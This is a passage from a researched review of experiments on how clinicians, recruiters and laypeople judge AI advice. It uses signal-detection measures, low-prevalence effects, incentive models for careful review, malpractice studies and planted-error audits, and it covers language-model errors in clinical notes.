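| c | about −0.6 | about −0.7 |
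| Share of overrides that are right | about 32% | about 31% |

The rise in overall agreement with the AI was statistically significant, but the rise in agreement with its errors was not. The explanations therefore seem to have made clinicians slightly more willing to accept advice, with no sign that clinicians became better at judging it.

Even without explanations, the clinicians were poor at telling correct advice from wrong advice. A clinician who diagnosed 66% of images correctly without seeing the AI's verdicts, and whose errors were independent of the AI's, would agree with only 34% of its wrong verdicts and have a d′ of about 0.8. The clinicians in the experiment accepted 63% of wrong verdicts. They may have found the same lesions difficult as the AI did, or seeing its verdicts may have led them to abandon correct diagnoses. We can't tell which from these figures.

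The explained version also showed how certain the AI was, which the researchers had adjusted to match how often it was right. Clinicians could have used low certainty as a warning, but their average trust, on a scale from 1 to 10, was 6.95 when the AI was certain and 6.96 when it was not. Their trust depended far more on whether the AI agreed with them. Across both versions with AI support, it averaged 7.55 when they shared the AI's diagnosis and 4.80 when they did not.

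Dermatologists may also find it hard to judge an explanation because they differ from one another in how they explain diagnoses. Chanda and colleagues measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much two clinicians overlapped in the features they named for the same lesion. The average overlap was 0.28, almost the same as the 0.27 between clinicians and the AI. An unfamiliar reason is therefore weak evidence that a diagnosis is wrong, since a colleague with the right diagnosis might also give one.

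An AI that uses the same visual features as dermatologists may even be harder for them to correct, because both may misjudge the same lesions. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that designing their AI this way gives up some of its ability to find patterns that people do not see.

### A later experiment with better results

A second experiment, reported in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), had a more favourable result. It tested 76 dermatologists with a more accurate version of the AI, which had a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on its main test set. Explanations raised the dermatologists' balanced accuracy from 79.9% to 82.7%, a statistically significant gain.

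The 2.8-point gain in accuracy in the 2025 experiment probably came partly from people rejecting more incorrect advice, because their agreement with the AI rose by only about 1.9 points. On a yes/no task, accepting more correct advice raises agreement and accuracy by the same amount, while accepting more incorrect advice raises agreement and lowers accuracy. Accuracy can therefore rise more than agreement only if people accept less incorrect advice. In the 2024 experiment, by contrast, agreement rose by 2.4 points and accuracy by only 0.9.

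The 0.9-point difference in the later experiment is too small to be firm evidence that dermatologists got better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. It also comes from comparing accuracy for all 76 dermatologists with agreement in only the 753 cases for which the researchers analysed eye movements. In both experiments, dermatologists saw the version with explanations last, so some of the improvement could have come from seeing the same images again.

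Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons for the better result. They showed only the explanation in which the AI was most confident, whereas the earlier system listed every feature it had detected, including doubtful ones. The dermatologists also no longer had to rate their confidence and trust for each image.

Dermatologists' eyes stopped at more points when their final diagnosis differed from the AI's than when it matched, averaging 19.6 versus 14.2 with the verdict alone and 22.7 versus 16.7 with explanations. Longer inspection does not necessarily lead to a better decision, though, and the researchers found no significant difference between the versions with and without explanations when they analyzed the AI's errors separately.

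Berger and colleagues analysed the 2024 experiment alongside 15 sets of results from laypeople who judged reviews with AI explanations. They expected explanations to raise d′ and lower c, but found no clear overall pattern in either. For the melanoma images, accuracy was about 3 points higher than with either version of the AI's advice when a second clinician who had not seen the advice settled disagreements.

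The gain from a second opinion was larger in Vodrahalli and colleagues' data, at 4.7 points, but with 20 dermatologists and 24 images, this could easily be chance. Their experiment did not include explanations, so it is only an example of what happens when dermatologists see a verdict alone.

### Separating acceptance from discrimination

The clearest measurement of the effect of richer displays comes from laypeople judging used-car prices. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 adults in Germany and Austria decided whether asking prices were reasonable or too high. All had some experience buying or assessing used cars, but none were professional dealers or appraisers. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave correct advice on 75% of the cars. One group saw only its overall verdict, while the other also saw one assessment based on the photographs and another based on the technical details. Half of each group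 also saw written explanations.

The published figures give these results over all cases, with 60 people in each row:

| Display | Accepted correct advice | Rejected incorrect advice | d′ | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 67.8% | 43.8% | 0.31 | −0.31 | 61.8% |
| Verdict and separate assessments | 72.1% | 36.4% | 0.24 | −0.47 | 63.1% |
| Verdict and explanation | 71.9% | 40.0% | 0.33 | −0.42 | 63.9% |
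| Verdict, separate assessments and explanations | 77.4% | 35.4% | 0.38 | −0.56 | 66.9% |

The richest display raised accuracy by 5.1 points, almost entirely because people accepted more advice. Its d′ was only slightly higher than the plainest display's, and with about 240 judgements of incorrect advice in each row, the difference could be due to chance. The change in c was too large to arise easily by chance. Even with the richest display, participants were less accurate than the 75% they would have scored by accepting every verdict.

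The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right on 75% of them, whether the two separate assessments agreed or disagreed. Agreement was therefore no evidence that the AI was right, but participants treated it as if it were. When the assessments agreed, showing them raised acceptance of correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and cut rejection of incorrect advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. When they disagreed, showing them made almost no difference.

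Both assessments came from the same model, so they could share its mistakes. A dermatologist could face the same problem with an AI that gives a probability, a heat map and a written reason that all point to melanoma. If all three come from the same misreading of the image, they add no evidence for the diagnosis, even though they look like three separate pieces of evidence.

The researchers suggest that their explanations didn't help participants tell correct advice from incorrect advice because the explanations described how the AI had reached its advice without adding evidence about the car. That may also be why the lesson about sun damage, which gave people a new fact to look for, worked better than most of the explanations that dermatologists saw with a verdict. The car experiment can't show how specialists would behave, although participants who knew more about cars rejected wrong advice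 more often.

### Physicians and laypeople

Expertise could determine whether an explanation helps people find errors or merely persuades them. *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two experiments on skin disease, one with 623 laypeople and one with 153 primary care physicians. The AI's advice came with one of four displays: its confidence alone, similar images, heat maps or text from a language model (HospiMedica, *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, 2026).

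Laypeople tended to defer to the AI when it was wrong, while clinicians more often recognised its errors, according to MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. Orson Xu, who led the research, told MIT that the people with the most to gain from AI are often the ones it is most likely to mislead. Similarly, in Tschandl and colleagues' experiment, the least experienced participants gained the most from good advice and changed their diagnoses most often.

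The physicians may have known the right diagnosis more often, so this does not show that they are better at judging explanations. Comparing the two groups' d′ would also require the rates at which each group accepted correct advice. The physicians worked in primary care, and skin specialists might do better still or might have less to gain.

Spitzer (2026) reports a radiology experiment in which physicians were 7.2% more accurate when a language model explained its reasoning step by step than when it gave only its answer, and 9.7% more accurate than when it listed possible diagnoses. The researchers believe that the reasoning helped physicians find and correct the model's errors. But as in the car experiment, physicians could also have become more accurate by accepting more correct advice.

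### Whether dermatology AI is better than dermatologists

In most of these experiments, the AI was more accurate than the average participant working alone, by about 12 percentage points in Tschandl and colleagues' experiment and 15 in the 2024 melanoma experiment. But the participants saw only photographs of lesions the researchers had selected, and could not examine the patient or compare the lesion with others on the patient's skin.

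Anriot and colleagues reported in *JAMA Dermatology* in June 2026 that experts still outperformed AI on realistic cases. *An AI-powered dermatology program led to more confident, accurate diagnoses* (Lutton, 2026) describes a randomised study that also favoured dermatologists. Members of the public tried to identify skin conditions from photographs. They were right 7.9% of the time when they searched the web, 22.8% with an AI's predictions and 36.2% when panels of dermatologists secretly supplied the predictions instead.

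AI does better on narrower tasks. In *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis*, an AI system outperformed dermatologists at telling melanomas from other lesions at several German centres. The researchers caution that choosing between two answers does not capture the complexity of clinical practice, and that their study included few patients with dark skin. An AI's accuracy can also drop sharply on images unlike those it was trained on. Tschandl and colleagues' network correctly diagnosed 76.2% of its benchmark images but only 53.9% of photographs that patients had taken of their own skin.

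The dermatology experiments therefore show only how clinicians handle advice from an AI that outperforms them on photographs. They did not test an AI that outperforms clinicians who can examine the patient. The results may underestimate how well dermatologists could catch errors in a clinic, where they know more about the patient, and overestimate how well they could catch the errors of a much better AI, which would make fewer obvious mistakes.

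The difference also affects whether a persuasive display is useful. In the 2024 melanoma experiment, clinicians were right on 66% of images and the AI on 81%. If their errors were independent, then in 1,000 cases the AI would be right in about 275 disagreements and the clinician in about 125. A display that persuaded clinicians to accept the AI's answer in an extra 10% of disagreements, without improving their judgement, would correct about 28 diagnoses and make about 13 correct ones wrong. If a specialist in a clinic were right on 90% of cases and the AI on 80%, the AI would be right in only 80 disagreements and the specialist in 180. The same display would then correct 8 diagnoses and make 18 correct ones wrong.

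## Rare errors, growing trust and the incentive to check

The clinicians in most of the radiology and dermatology experiments saw several wrong AI outputs in a short time. A specialist who works with a very accurate AI may go days without seeing one. That could change how carefully the specialist checks the AI's outputs, even if they know as much medicine as before.

### Why people miss rare targets

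People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner first showed it in the laboratory with an artificial baggage-screening task. Participants missed 7% of targets when half of the trials contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. Researchers have since found the effect when people search for road hazards and when they examine images of breasts and skin, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports.

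Specialists also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the routine work of a hospital's screening service. They spread the cases over nine months so that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session where cancer was common. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in routine work than in that session. Harder images cannot explain the difference because the cancers were the same, although a research session differs from routine work in other ways.

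People who miss more targets may be seeing them less well, or they may need more evidence before reporting one. Their false alarm rate helps show which. Suppose a searcher misses 7% of targets and raises a false alarm on 7% of the images without one, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.95. If misses rise to 30% only because the searcher wants more evidence, false alarms should fall to about 0.8%. If misses rise to 30% but false alarms stay at 7%, d′ has dropped to 2.

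When targets are rare, false alarms fall along with correct detections in most experiments, which points to a shifted cut-off, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. But people also look at fewer objects in each image. Someone who stops searching early has no evidence about the parts they never looked at, which is a real loss of sensitivity. This loss is hard to detect from error rates, because a shorter search also gives fewer chances to raise a false alarm. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) also attribute misses to lapses of attention, based on an experiment in which 60 people searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials.

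When an expert reviews AI advice, the AI's errors are the rare targets. If their rarity only shifted the expert's cut-off, c would become more negative and d′ would stay the same. Part of that shift is sensible, because the best cut-off moves towards acceptance as the AI improves. If the expert instead looked less carefully, d′ would fall, because the expert would be less able to tell right advice from wrong. Applying the baggage and tumour results to AI advice is an inference, because participants in those experiments looked for objects in images rather than mistakes in advice.

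### Mammograms with half the women ill

In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), three Swedish radiologists read the mammograms of 758 women, half of whom had cancer, first without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious areas. In both sessions, two radiologists assessed each woman's mammograms, and two of the three then discussed any case that either reader had flagged.

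With AI, the share of cancers they found (sensitivity) fell by 7%, the share of healthy women they cleared (specificity) rose by 28%, and reading time fell by 38%, from 21 to 13 seconds. These are relative changes. In percentage points, sensitivity fell by 6 and specificity rose by 19. The d′ in the next table measures how well each reading separated cancer from healthy tissue, rather than right advice from wrong:

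| Reading | Cancers found | Healthy women cleared | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening, 2010 to 2013 | 61% | 98% | 2.4 |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% | 1.3 |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% | 1.8 |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% | 2.2 |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think that the radiologists gradually realised how common cancer was in the study and became readier to flag it, and that using the developers' system then moved them back towards its balance between misses and false alarms. A previous study had calibrated the system to match radiologists in ordinary screening. Between the two sessions, the readers withdrew a suspicion 168 times and added one only 6 times. The woman had cancer in 57 of the 168 cases. In 161 of them, the readers had given the lesion the mildest grade of suspicion, so they rarely followed the AI in missing a cancer when the image showed strong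 evidence of one.

The study does not isolate the effect of prevalence. Half of the women had cancer in both sessions, so prevalence cannot explain the change between them. The comparison with the original screening doesn't isolate it either, because different radiologists did that screening and could also see biopsy histories and reported symptoms. The session with AI always came second, so practice may account for some of the time saved. The study is even weaker evidence about rare AI errors, because the AI was wrong about 18% of the women.

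In ordinary screening, the AI would raise false alarms far more often than it would miss cancers. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives a rate of three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America. At that rate, an AI with the same accuracy would miss about one cancer and raise about 40 false alarms per 1,000 women. Radiologists would get regular practice at dismissing false alarms and almost none at noticing cancers the AI had missed.

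### Trust in a reliable system

People miss errors partly because the errors are rare and partly because they stop checking a system that has usually been right. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, cites Bainbridge's observation that automation leaves people with the tasks they are worst at, which are monitoring a system that usually works and stepping in when it fails in an unfamiliar way. In laboratory experiments by Bailey and Scerbo (2007), people were worse at noticing an automated system's failures when the system was more reliable.

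*Human-AI collaboration*, by Collins, describes an experiment in which Dell'Acqua had professional recruiters assess résumés with help from an AI. Some used an AI that was right 75% of the time, and others used a better one. Those with the better AI spent less time and effort on each résumé, followed its recommendations blindly and did not improve over time, a pattern Dell'Acqua called "falling asleep at the wheel". Those with the weaker AI stayed more alert and critical, and their own skills improved.

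Spending less effort can be reasonable when an AI is good, but a recruiter who has barely read a résumé has little basis for judging the advice about it. Telling that recruiter to be more sceptical would produce more overrides without making them any better at catching incorrect advice. The experiment also suggests a slower effect, in which people who rely on a good AI miss practice that would have made them better at checking it. Recruiters can seldom verify their judgements as pathologists can, so the size of either effect in medicine is unknown. Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment opened with ten correct suggestions, a very short record compared with months of reliable service.

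### Whether doctors learn from results

Doctors could correct misplaced trust in AI by watching what happens to their patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether they do in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*. Physicians treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether that patient recovered.

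In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, with 118 physicians, the drug was useless and 70% recovered either way. At the end the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100:

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
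| Working drug: average rating | 70 | 51 | 50 for both |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: average rating | 68 | 47 | 0 for both |

The physicians' treatment choices helped hide the AI's mistake. On these figures, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 48% of the others recovered in the first experiment, only because more of the "highly sensitive" patients got the drug. To see that the labels were useless, a physician had to compare treated patients across the two groups, and do the same for untreated patients. But the average physician left only about 3 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

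That excuse is weaker in the second experiment, where both groups recovered equally often. The physicians still saw about twice as many treated patients recover in the "highly sensitive" group, because they had treated twice as many. Vinas and colleagues argue that when treatment and recovery are both frequent, they create an illusion that the treatment causes the recovery. The more often physicians gave the useless drug, the more effective they tended to think it was.

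The experiments don't show that the physicians trusted the labels because they came from an AI. No group received labels from another source, and the researchers had earlier found the same pattern in laypeople without describing the classification as AI-based. In the first experiment, physicians who thought the AI was more reliable didn't give the drug measurably more or less often. Vinas and colleagues also accept that a doctor who knows nothing else about a disease may reasonably defer to an established system.

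Real feedback is usually worse than this. If a dermatologist accepts an AI's judgment that a lesion is benign and takes no biopsy, nobody may ever find out that it was a melanoma. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a model by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which people who supervise a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are, partly because they verify only some of its decisions. An expert's trust could therefore stay too high or too low for years.

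### The price of careful checking

Even an expert who knows exactly how often the AI is wrong may have little reason to look for its errors. Bastani and Cachon call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. In their model, an employer cannot see how carefully a reviewer works and can only reward correct results. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, restate this paradox as a special case of a more general result.

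Let q be the AI's accuracy, as before, and let *s* be the share of the AI's errors that a careful reviewer catches. A reviewer who submits the AI's answer unread is right with probability q. A careful one is right with probability

1 − (1 − q)(1 − *s*)

which is higher by (1 − q)*s*. If the reviewer earns a bonus R for each correct answer and a careful check costs them effort worth *k*, checking pays only if

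R ≥ *k* / [(1 − q)*s*]

Suppose that a check costs the reviewer $1 of effort and catches 80% of the AI's errors, and that each uncaught error costs the hospital $1,000. The hospital then faces these sums per case:

| AI accuracy | Bonus needed per correct answer | Average bonus paid per case | Value of a careful check to the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $6.25 | $6.00 | $160 |
| 90% | $12.50 | $12.25 | $80 |
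| 95% | $25.00 | $24.75 | $40 |
| 99% | $125.00 | $124.75 | $8 |

At 99% accuracy, a check that takes $1 of effort still saves $8. But to make that effort worthwhile for the reviewer, the hospital has to offer a bonus so large that a reviewer who never checks would collect an average of $123.75 per case. In this example, the hospital would stop paying for checks once the AI's accuracy passed about 96%.

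Yin and colleagues prove that better-designed bonuses do not remove the problem. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct answers, the payment needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − q). Under any other rule that rewards accuracy alone, it may grow more slowly but still has no upper limit. The proofs assume that payments cannot be negative. If a hospital could charge reviewers a flat fee for each case, it would recover most of the bonus, but few doctors would accept such a contract.

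According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a rational organisation might instead delay adopting better AI, run the AI without review and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Review takes less effort if the AI is predictably strong on some tasks and weak on others, because people then know which tasks to check.

The model describes self-interested reviewers, whereas most doctors earn a salary and care about their patients. Knowledge at Wharton argues that professional norms alone cannot sustain attention when an AI rarely fails, but the model assumes this and does not test it. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, a laboratory study, rewards reduced the low-prevalence effect. This is some evidence that people search partly according to what they stand to gain, but it does not show how much a radiologist's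 vigilance would fall.

### The legal risk of disagreeing

Malpractice law also makes errors costly to doctors, and it can penalize them more for overriding an AI than for an ordinary mistake. In June 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues published a study in *NEJM AI* that gave more than 1,300 people two hypothetical lawsuits against a radiologist, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed lung cancer (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025).

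Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports that in both cases, more participants sided with the patient when an AI had flagged the abnormality and the radiologist had not than when the AI had agreed with the radiologist. When the AI had flagged it, 72.9% sided with the patient in the first case and 78.7% in the second. Fewer participants ruled against the radiologist if they learned how often the AI was wrong.

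These cases cover only one kind of disagreement, in which the AI reports disease, the radiologist doesn't, and the AI is right. Radiologists who fear such a lawsuit have a reason to follow up even AI marks they believe are false, as two readers in the aneurysm experiment acknowledged. Bernstein told Axios that this could lead to more defensive medicine, with extra scans that raise costs and worry patients.

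Rejecting AI advice can sometimes look reasonable, however. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge a doctor whose patient with ovarian cancer came to harm after chemotherapy. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. The analysis covered 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. In Germany, malpractice verdicts depend heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

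On a scale from 1 to 7, the Americans rated the reasonableness of the doctor's decision at 5.45 when the doctor accepted standard advice and 4.74 when the doctor rejected it. The German physicians gave 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, whether the doctor accepted it made no meaningful difference to the ratings in any group. A doctor who rejects standard advice departs from both the AI and normal practice, while one who rejects unusual advice still follows normal practice. The legal pressure to accept AI advice therefore seems strongest when the advice is conventional, and a wrong but conventional recommendation may be the hardest to override.

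These studies measure what people think of doctors, but doctors may not act on the risk. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, an evaluation of chest X-ray software in Britain's National Health Service, reports that some radiologists were wary of disagreeing with the software at first but soon became comfortable overriding it. They pointed out that they had the patient's history, which the software lacked. These findings come from interviews, so they don't show how often the radiologists were right to override the software.

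In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, Bernstein and colleagues later tested with 282 participants whether the way a radiologist works with AI changes the verdict. Bettelheim reports that double-checking the AI's results could lower a doctor's legal risk. If courts took the same view, they would reward visible effort as well as correct results, which would ease the problem in Bastani and Cachon's model. But a radiologist can record that they double-checked a result without having done so carefully.

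### Planting errors in routine work

Laboratory studies may overstate how many AI errors experts catch in practice. Planted errors made up 30% of the test cases in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment and a quarter of those in Gaube and colleagues'. If AI errors behave like other rare targets, people will notice a larger share of them at those rates than at 1%. Participants also know they are being tested, which may make them more careful. On the other hand, a doctor in a clinic can use the patient's history and has a real patient to protect, so the net difference could vary by task.

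Hospitals could measure this by planting known errors in everyday work, as Evans and colleagues did with known cancers. For each test case, the hospital would randomly show the radiologist either a correct or an incorrect AI reading. It could then calculate d′ and c from how often radiologists accepted each kind of reading for the same set of images. To find out how much the rarity of errors matters, it could show the same cases to comparable radiologists in a laboratory session where errors are common. If c differed between the two settings but d′ did not, radiologists would only be more willing to accept advice in routine work. A lower d′ in routine work would suggest that they were also looking less carefully.

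Such a test needs many cases, because a few dozen errors give only a rough estimate. Planting even 50 errors at a rate of one per 200 cases requires 10,000 cases. Planting errors also makes errors more common. At this rate, it would raise the error rate from 1% to about 1.5% for an AI that is 99% accurate, and from 0.1% to about 0.6% for one that is 99.9% accurate. With a very accurate AI, most of the errors radiologists encountered would therefore be planted, and the test itself could make them more alert.

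To produce that effect, Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying reviewers a bonus for each one they correct. In the earlier example, if 5% of cases contained a planted error, a $25 bonus would make a careful check worthwhile. Bonuses would average $1 per case whether the AI was right 80% or 99% of the time, and preparing the errors would add to the cost.

Experiments on visual search give less reason for optimism. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the low-prevalence effect, and only one helped people find more rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. That remedy, short bursts of searching with common targets and feedback, also increased false alarms, as would happen if people had become more willing to report a target. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, adding test cases with known targets did not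 help people find more real targets than having two people screen every image did.

Reviewers may recognise an artificial planted error as a test, so Yin and colleagues suggest reusing real AI errors that people have corrected in the past. But somebody noticed those errors, so a high catch rate on them would be weak evidence about errors that mislead everyone. Hospitals could instead use errors that were discovered only later, through a biopsy or a cancer that appeared between screenings. They would also have to intercept every planted error before it could affect a patient's care.

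## Language models: whether professionals catch errors in fluent written advice

Researchers can easily plant a wrong AI reading in a radiologist's worklist when the reading is one word. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write paragraphs, such as a diagnosis with reasons, a treatment recommendation with references, or a draft of a patient's discharge papers. Professionals have more to go on when they check such text than when they check a one-word reading, but the text can also be wrong in many more places.

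### What there is to check

A radiologist checks a label against the image it describes, but a physician checking written advice also has to check the evidence it cites. Suppose a model recommends a blood thinner for an elderly patient with failing kidneys and cites three trials. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, divides the checking into three steps. First, the physician must confirm that the trials exist and contain what the model attributes to them. Second, the physician must decide whether the model interpreted them correctly, since it may have missed that the trials excluded patients with poor kidney function. Third, the physician must judge whether the recommendation follows from all the evidence and suits this patient.

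The physician can complete the first step by following a link. The other two require the physician to understand the evidence about as well as someone who had answered the question without the model. The last step can fail even when every sentence is true, and Ashoo knows of little direct evidence on whether physicians notice a faulty conclusion when all the citations are accurate.

The model also generates the reasons it gives, and they may not describe how it reached its answer. A physician who finds them convincing has checked an argument for the conclusion, which is useful, but the model might have produced an equally convincing argument for a different conclusion.

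Errors that are rare per sentence can still be common per document. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites work by Asgari and colleagues, who had clinicians examine 12,999 sentences from experiments with model-written clinical notes. They found hallucinations, statements with no basis in the original data, at a rate of 1.47%, and judged 44% of them serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. If hallucinations occurred independently, about a quarter of 20-sentence notes would contain at least one. The omission rate was higher, at 3.45%, and because nothing in the text marks an omission, readers have to remember what should be there to find it.

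Checking can therefore take as much effort as doing the task. In Bastani and Cachon's model, the more effort checking takes, the larger the bonus a reviewer needs to make it worthwhile. This seems to match how people behave. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more to an AI's output when it is harder to verify independently.

### Drafts that clinicians correct and sign

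Clinicians catch some kinds of written error far better than others. A trial posted on the preprint server medRxiv in October 2026, which Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*, describes, randomly assigned 153 children leaving an emergency department to one of two kinds of discharge papers. Staff either assembled them from standard templates or started from a language model's draft. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with AI drafts. The errors were the model's own, and the clinicians met them in real work:

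| Error in the draft | Number | Clinicians removed or corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Addition that the record did not support | 22 | 18 (82%) |
| Abbreviation expanded into the wrong words | 22 | 6 (27%) |

Clinicians who have just examined a child may notice an invented symptom because they know nobody mentioned it. They may miss a wrong expansion of shorthand because they already know what the shorthand means and read what they expect to read. None of the discrepancies left in the final medical records was seriously consequential.

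The clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts, so they usually did more than sign them. But the number of edits is a poor measure of how well they checked, because 16 of the 22 wrong expansions remained in the signed versions. To find such errors, a hospital would have to compare both the original draft and the signed version with the patient's record.

Editing can also make a good draft worse. JUCM, a journal of urgent care medicine, describes a South Korean study in which six emergency physicians produced discharge notes for 50 cases. On a scale from 1 to 5, notes they wrote themselves scored 4.03 for completeness, notes they edited from a model's draft scored 4.23, and the unedited drafts scored 4.34. Editing lowered the average completeness score, though the physicians may have cut some details deliberately.

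### Planted errors and trained physicians

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (*NEJM AI*, April 2026) is the best-known trial of planted errors in language-model advice. It tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes for six written cases. They could use or ignore recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and could also consult conventional resources. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for 22 of the physicians. The other 22 received recommendations without errors.

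| | Error-free recommendations | Errors in three of six |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the differences were 14.0 and 18.3 percentage points, and neither was likely to be due to chance. These differences understate the effect of a single error, because half of the recommendations the second group received were correct. If the second group did as well as the first on the three unaltered cases, its physicians were right about 62% of the time on the three cases with errors, or about 54% using the adjusted difference.

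Many of the physicians who got those cases right may never have read the wrong advice. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The estimates above imply a d′ of at least 1.4 over all cases, but that figure counts physicians who didn't consult ChatGPT as having rejected its errors. The trial also had no group without AI, so it cannot show how much of the d′ reflects medical knowledge the physicians already had.

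All 44 physicians in this trial had training in AI use. The trial shows that trained physicians remain vulnerable to automation bias, but it can't support Ashoo's conclusion that training made no difference, because untrained physicians might have done worse.

Less experienced clinicians missed most errors in another experiment, which *npj Digital Medicine* published in September 2026. Ashoo reports that junior clinicians in simulated encounters detected 15.8% of the hallucinations in medical information that GPT-4o had written, and 13% of the clinicians detected none. The clinicians as a group did no better when the stakes for the patient were higher.

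How well the junior clinicians could tell hallucinations from accurate statements depends on how often they wrongly flagged accurate statements, as well as on their 15.8% detection rate. If they had flagged 2% of accurate statements, their d′, a measure of this ability, would be about 1.05, similar to that of the experts in several experiments with images. If they had flagged 16%, it would be about zero. Either way, they would have missed about five in six hallucinations, which is what matters to the patient.

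### Comparing shown and hidden advice

When a physician and a model give the same wrong diagnosis, the physician may have adopted the model's answer or made the same mistake independently. Researchers can separate the two by generating the model's advice for every case but showing it for only a random half. Physicians will match some wrong advice they never saw, and the effect of the advice is how much more often they match it when they do see it.

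Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, used this design. Thirteen family physicians in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, drawn from 40 deliberately difficult cases. An assistant based on GPT-4o and a smaller version of it listened to each conversation and suggested diagnoses. The physicians saw its suggestions in 140 consultations, while in the other 120 it ran unseen in the background. Counting each physician's first diagnosis gives these results:

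| Suggestions | Matched a correct suggestion | Matched an incorrect suggestion | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | 73 of 89 (82%) | 29 of 51 (57%) | 0.74 | −0.54 |
| Hidden | 47 of 73 (64%) | 19 of 47 (40%) | 0.61 | −0.06 |

When the assistant's advice was wrong, the physicians gave the same wrong answer 57% of the time. They also gave it in 40% of consultations in which they had seen no advice (second row), so most of the matches were probably errors they would have made anyway. The assistant's estimated influence is the remaining 17 points. That difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.09), and after adjustment the plausible range ran from a 3-point fall to a 37-point rise. A study would need about 140 wrong suggestions in each group, nearly three times as many as this one had, to have a good chance of confirming a true effect of this size.

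When the physicians saw the assistant's suggestions, their answers matched them more often, by similar amounts whether the suggestions were right or wrong. The physicians became more willing to agree with the assistant but showed little sign that they could tell which suggestions to accept. Most of the d′ of 0.74 was already present when they could not see the advice. This is the clearest demonstration with a language model that a positive d′ over all cases can come from a doctor's own knowledge.

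The same figures suggest that seeing wrong suggestions did some harm. Assuming that a first diagnosis was right whenever it matched a correct suggestion, physicians were right in 14 of 47 consultations (30%) when the wrong suggestion was hidden from them, but in only 6 of 51 (12%) when they could see it. The researchers did not set out to test this comparison, and the numbers are small. But it can capture harm that the matching rate misses, because a wrong suggestion may lead a physician away from the correct diagnosis to an answer that is neither correct nor the one suggested.

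The assistant still helped overall. Physicians included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with it and 65% without it. Accuracy rose most on the hardest quarter of cases, by about 44 percentage points, and fell by about 8 points on the easiest quarter. The researchers measured difficulty from the same physicians' unaided answers, so chance will have exaggerated this contrast. Physicians working without the assistant could not look anything up. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

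### Reasons that persuade

People might trust a wrong answer more when it is written fluently than when it is given as a bare label. Sánchez calls this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly. Two experiments with radiologists come close to testing it, by varying either how much or how well the model explains its answer.

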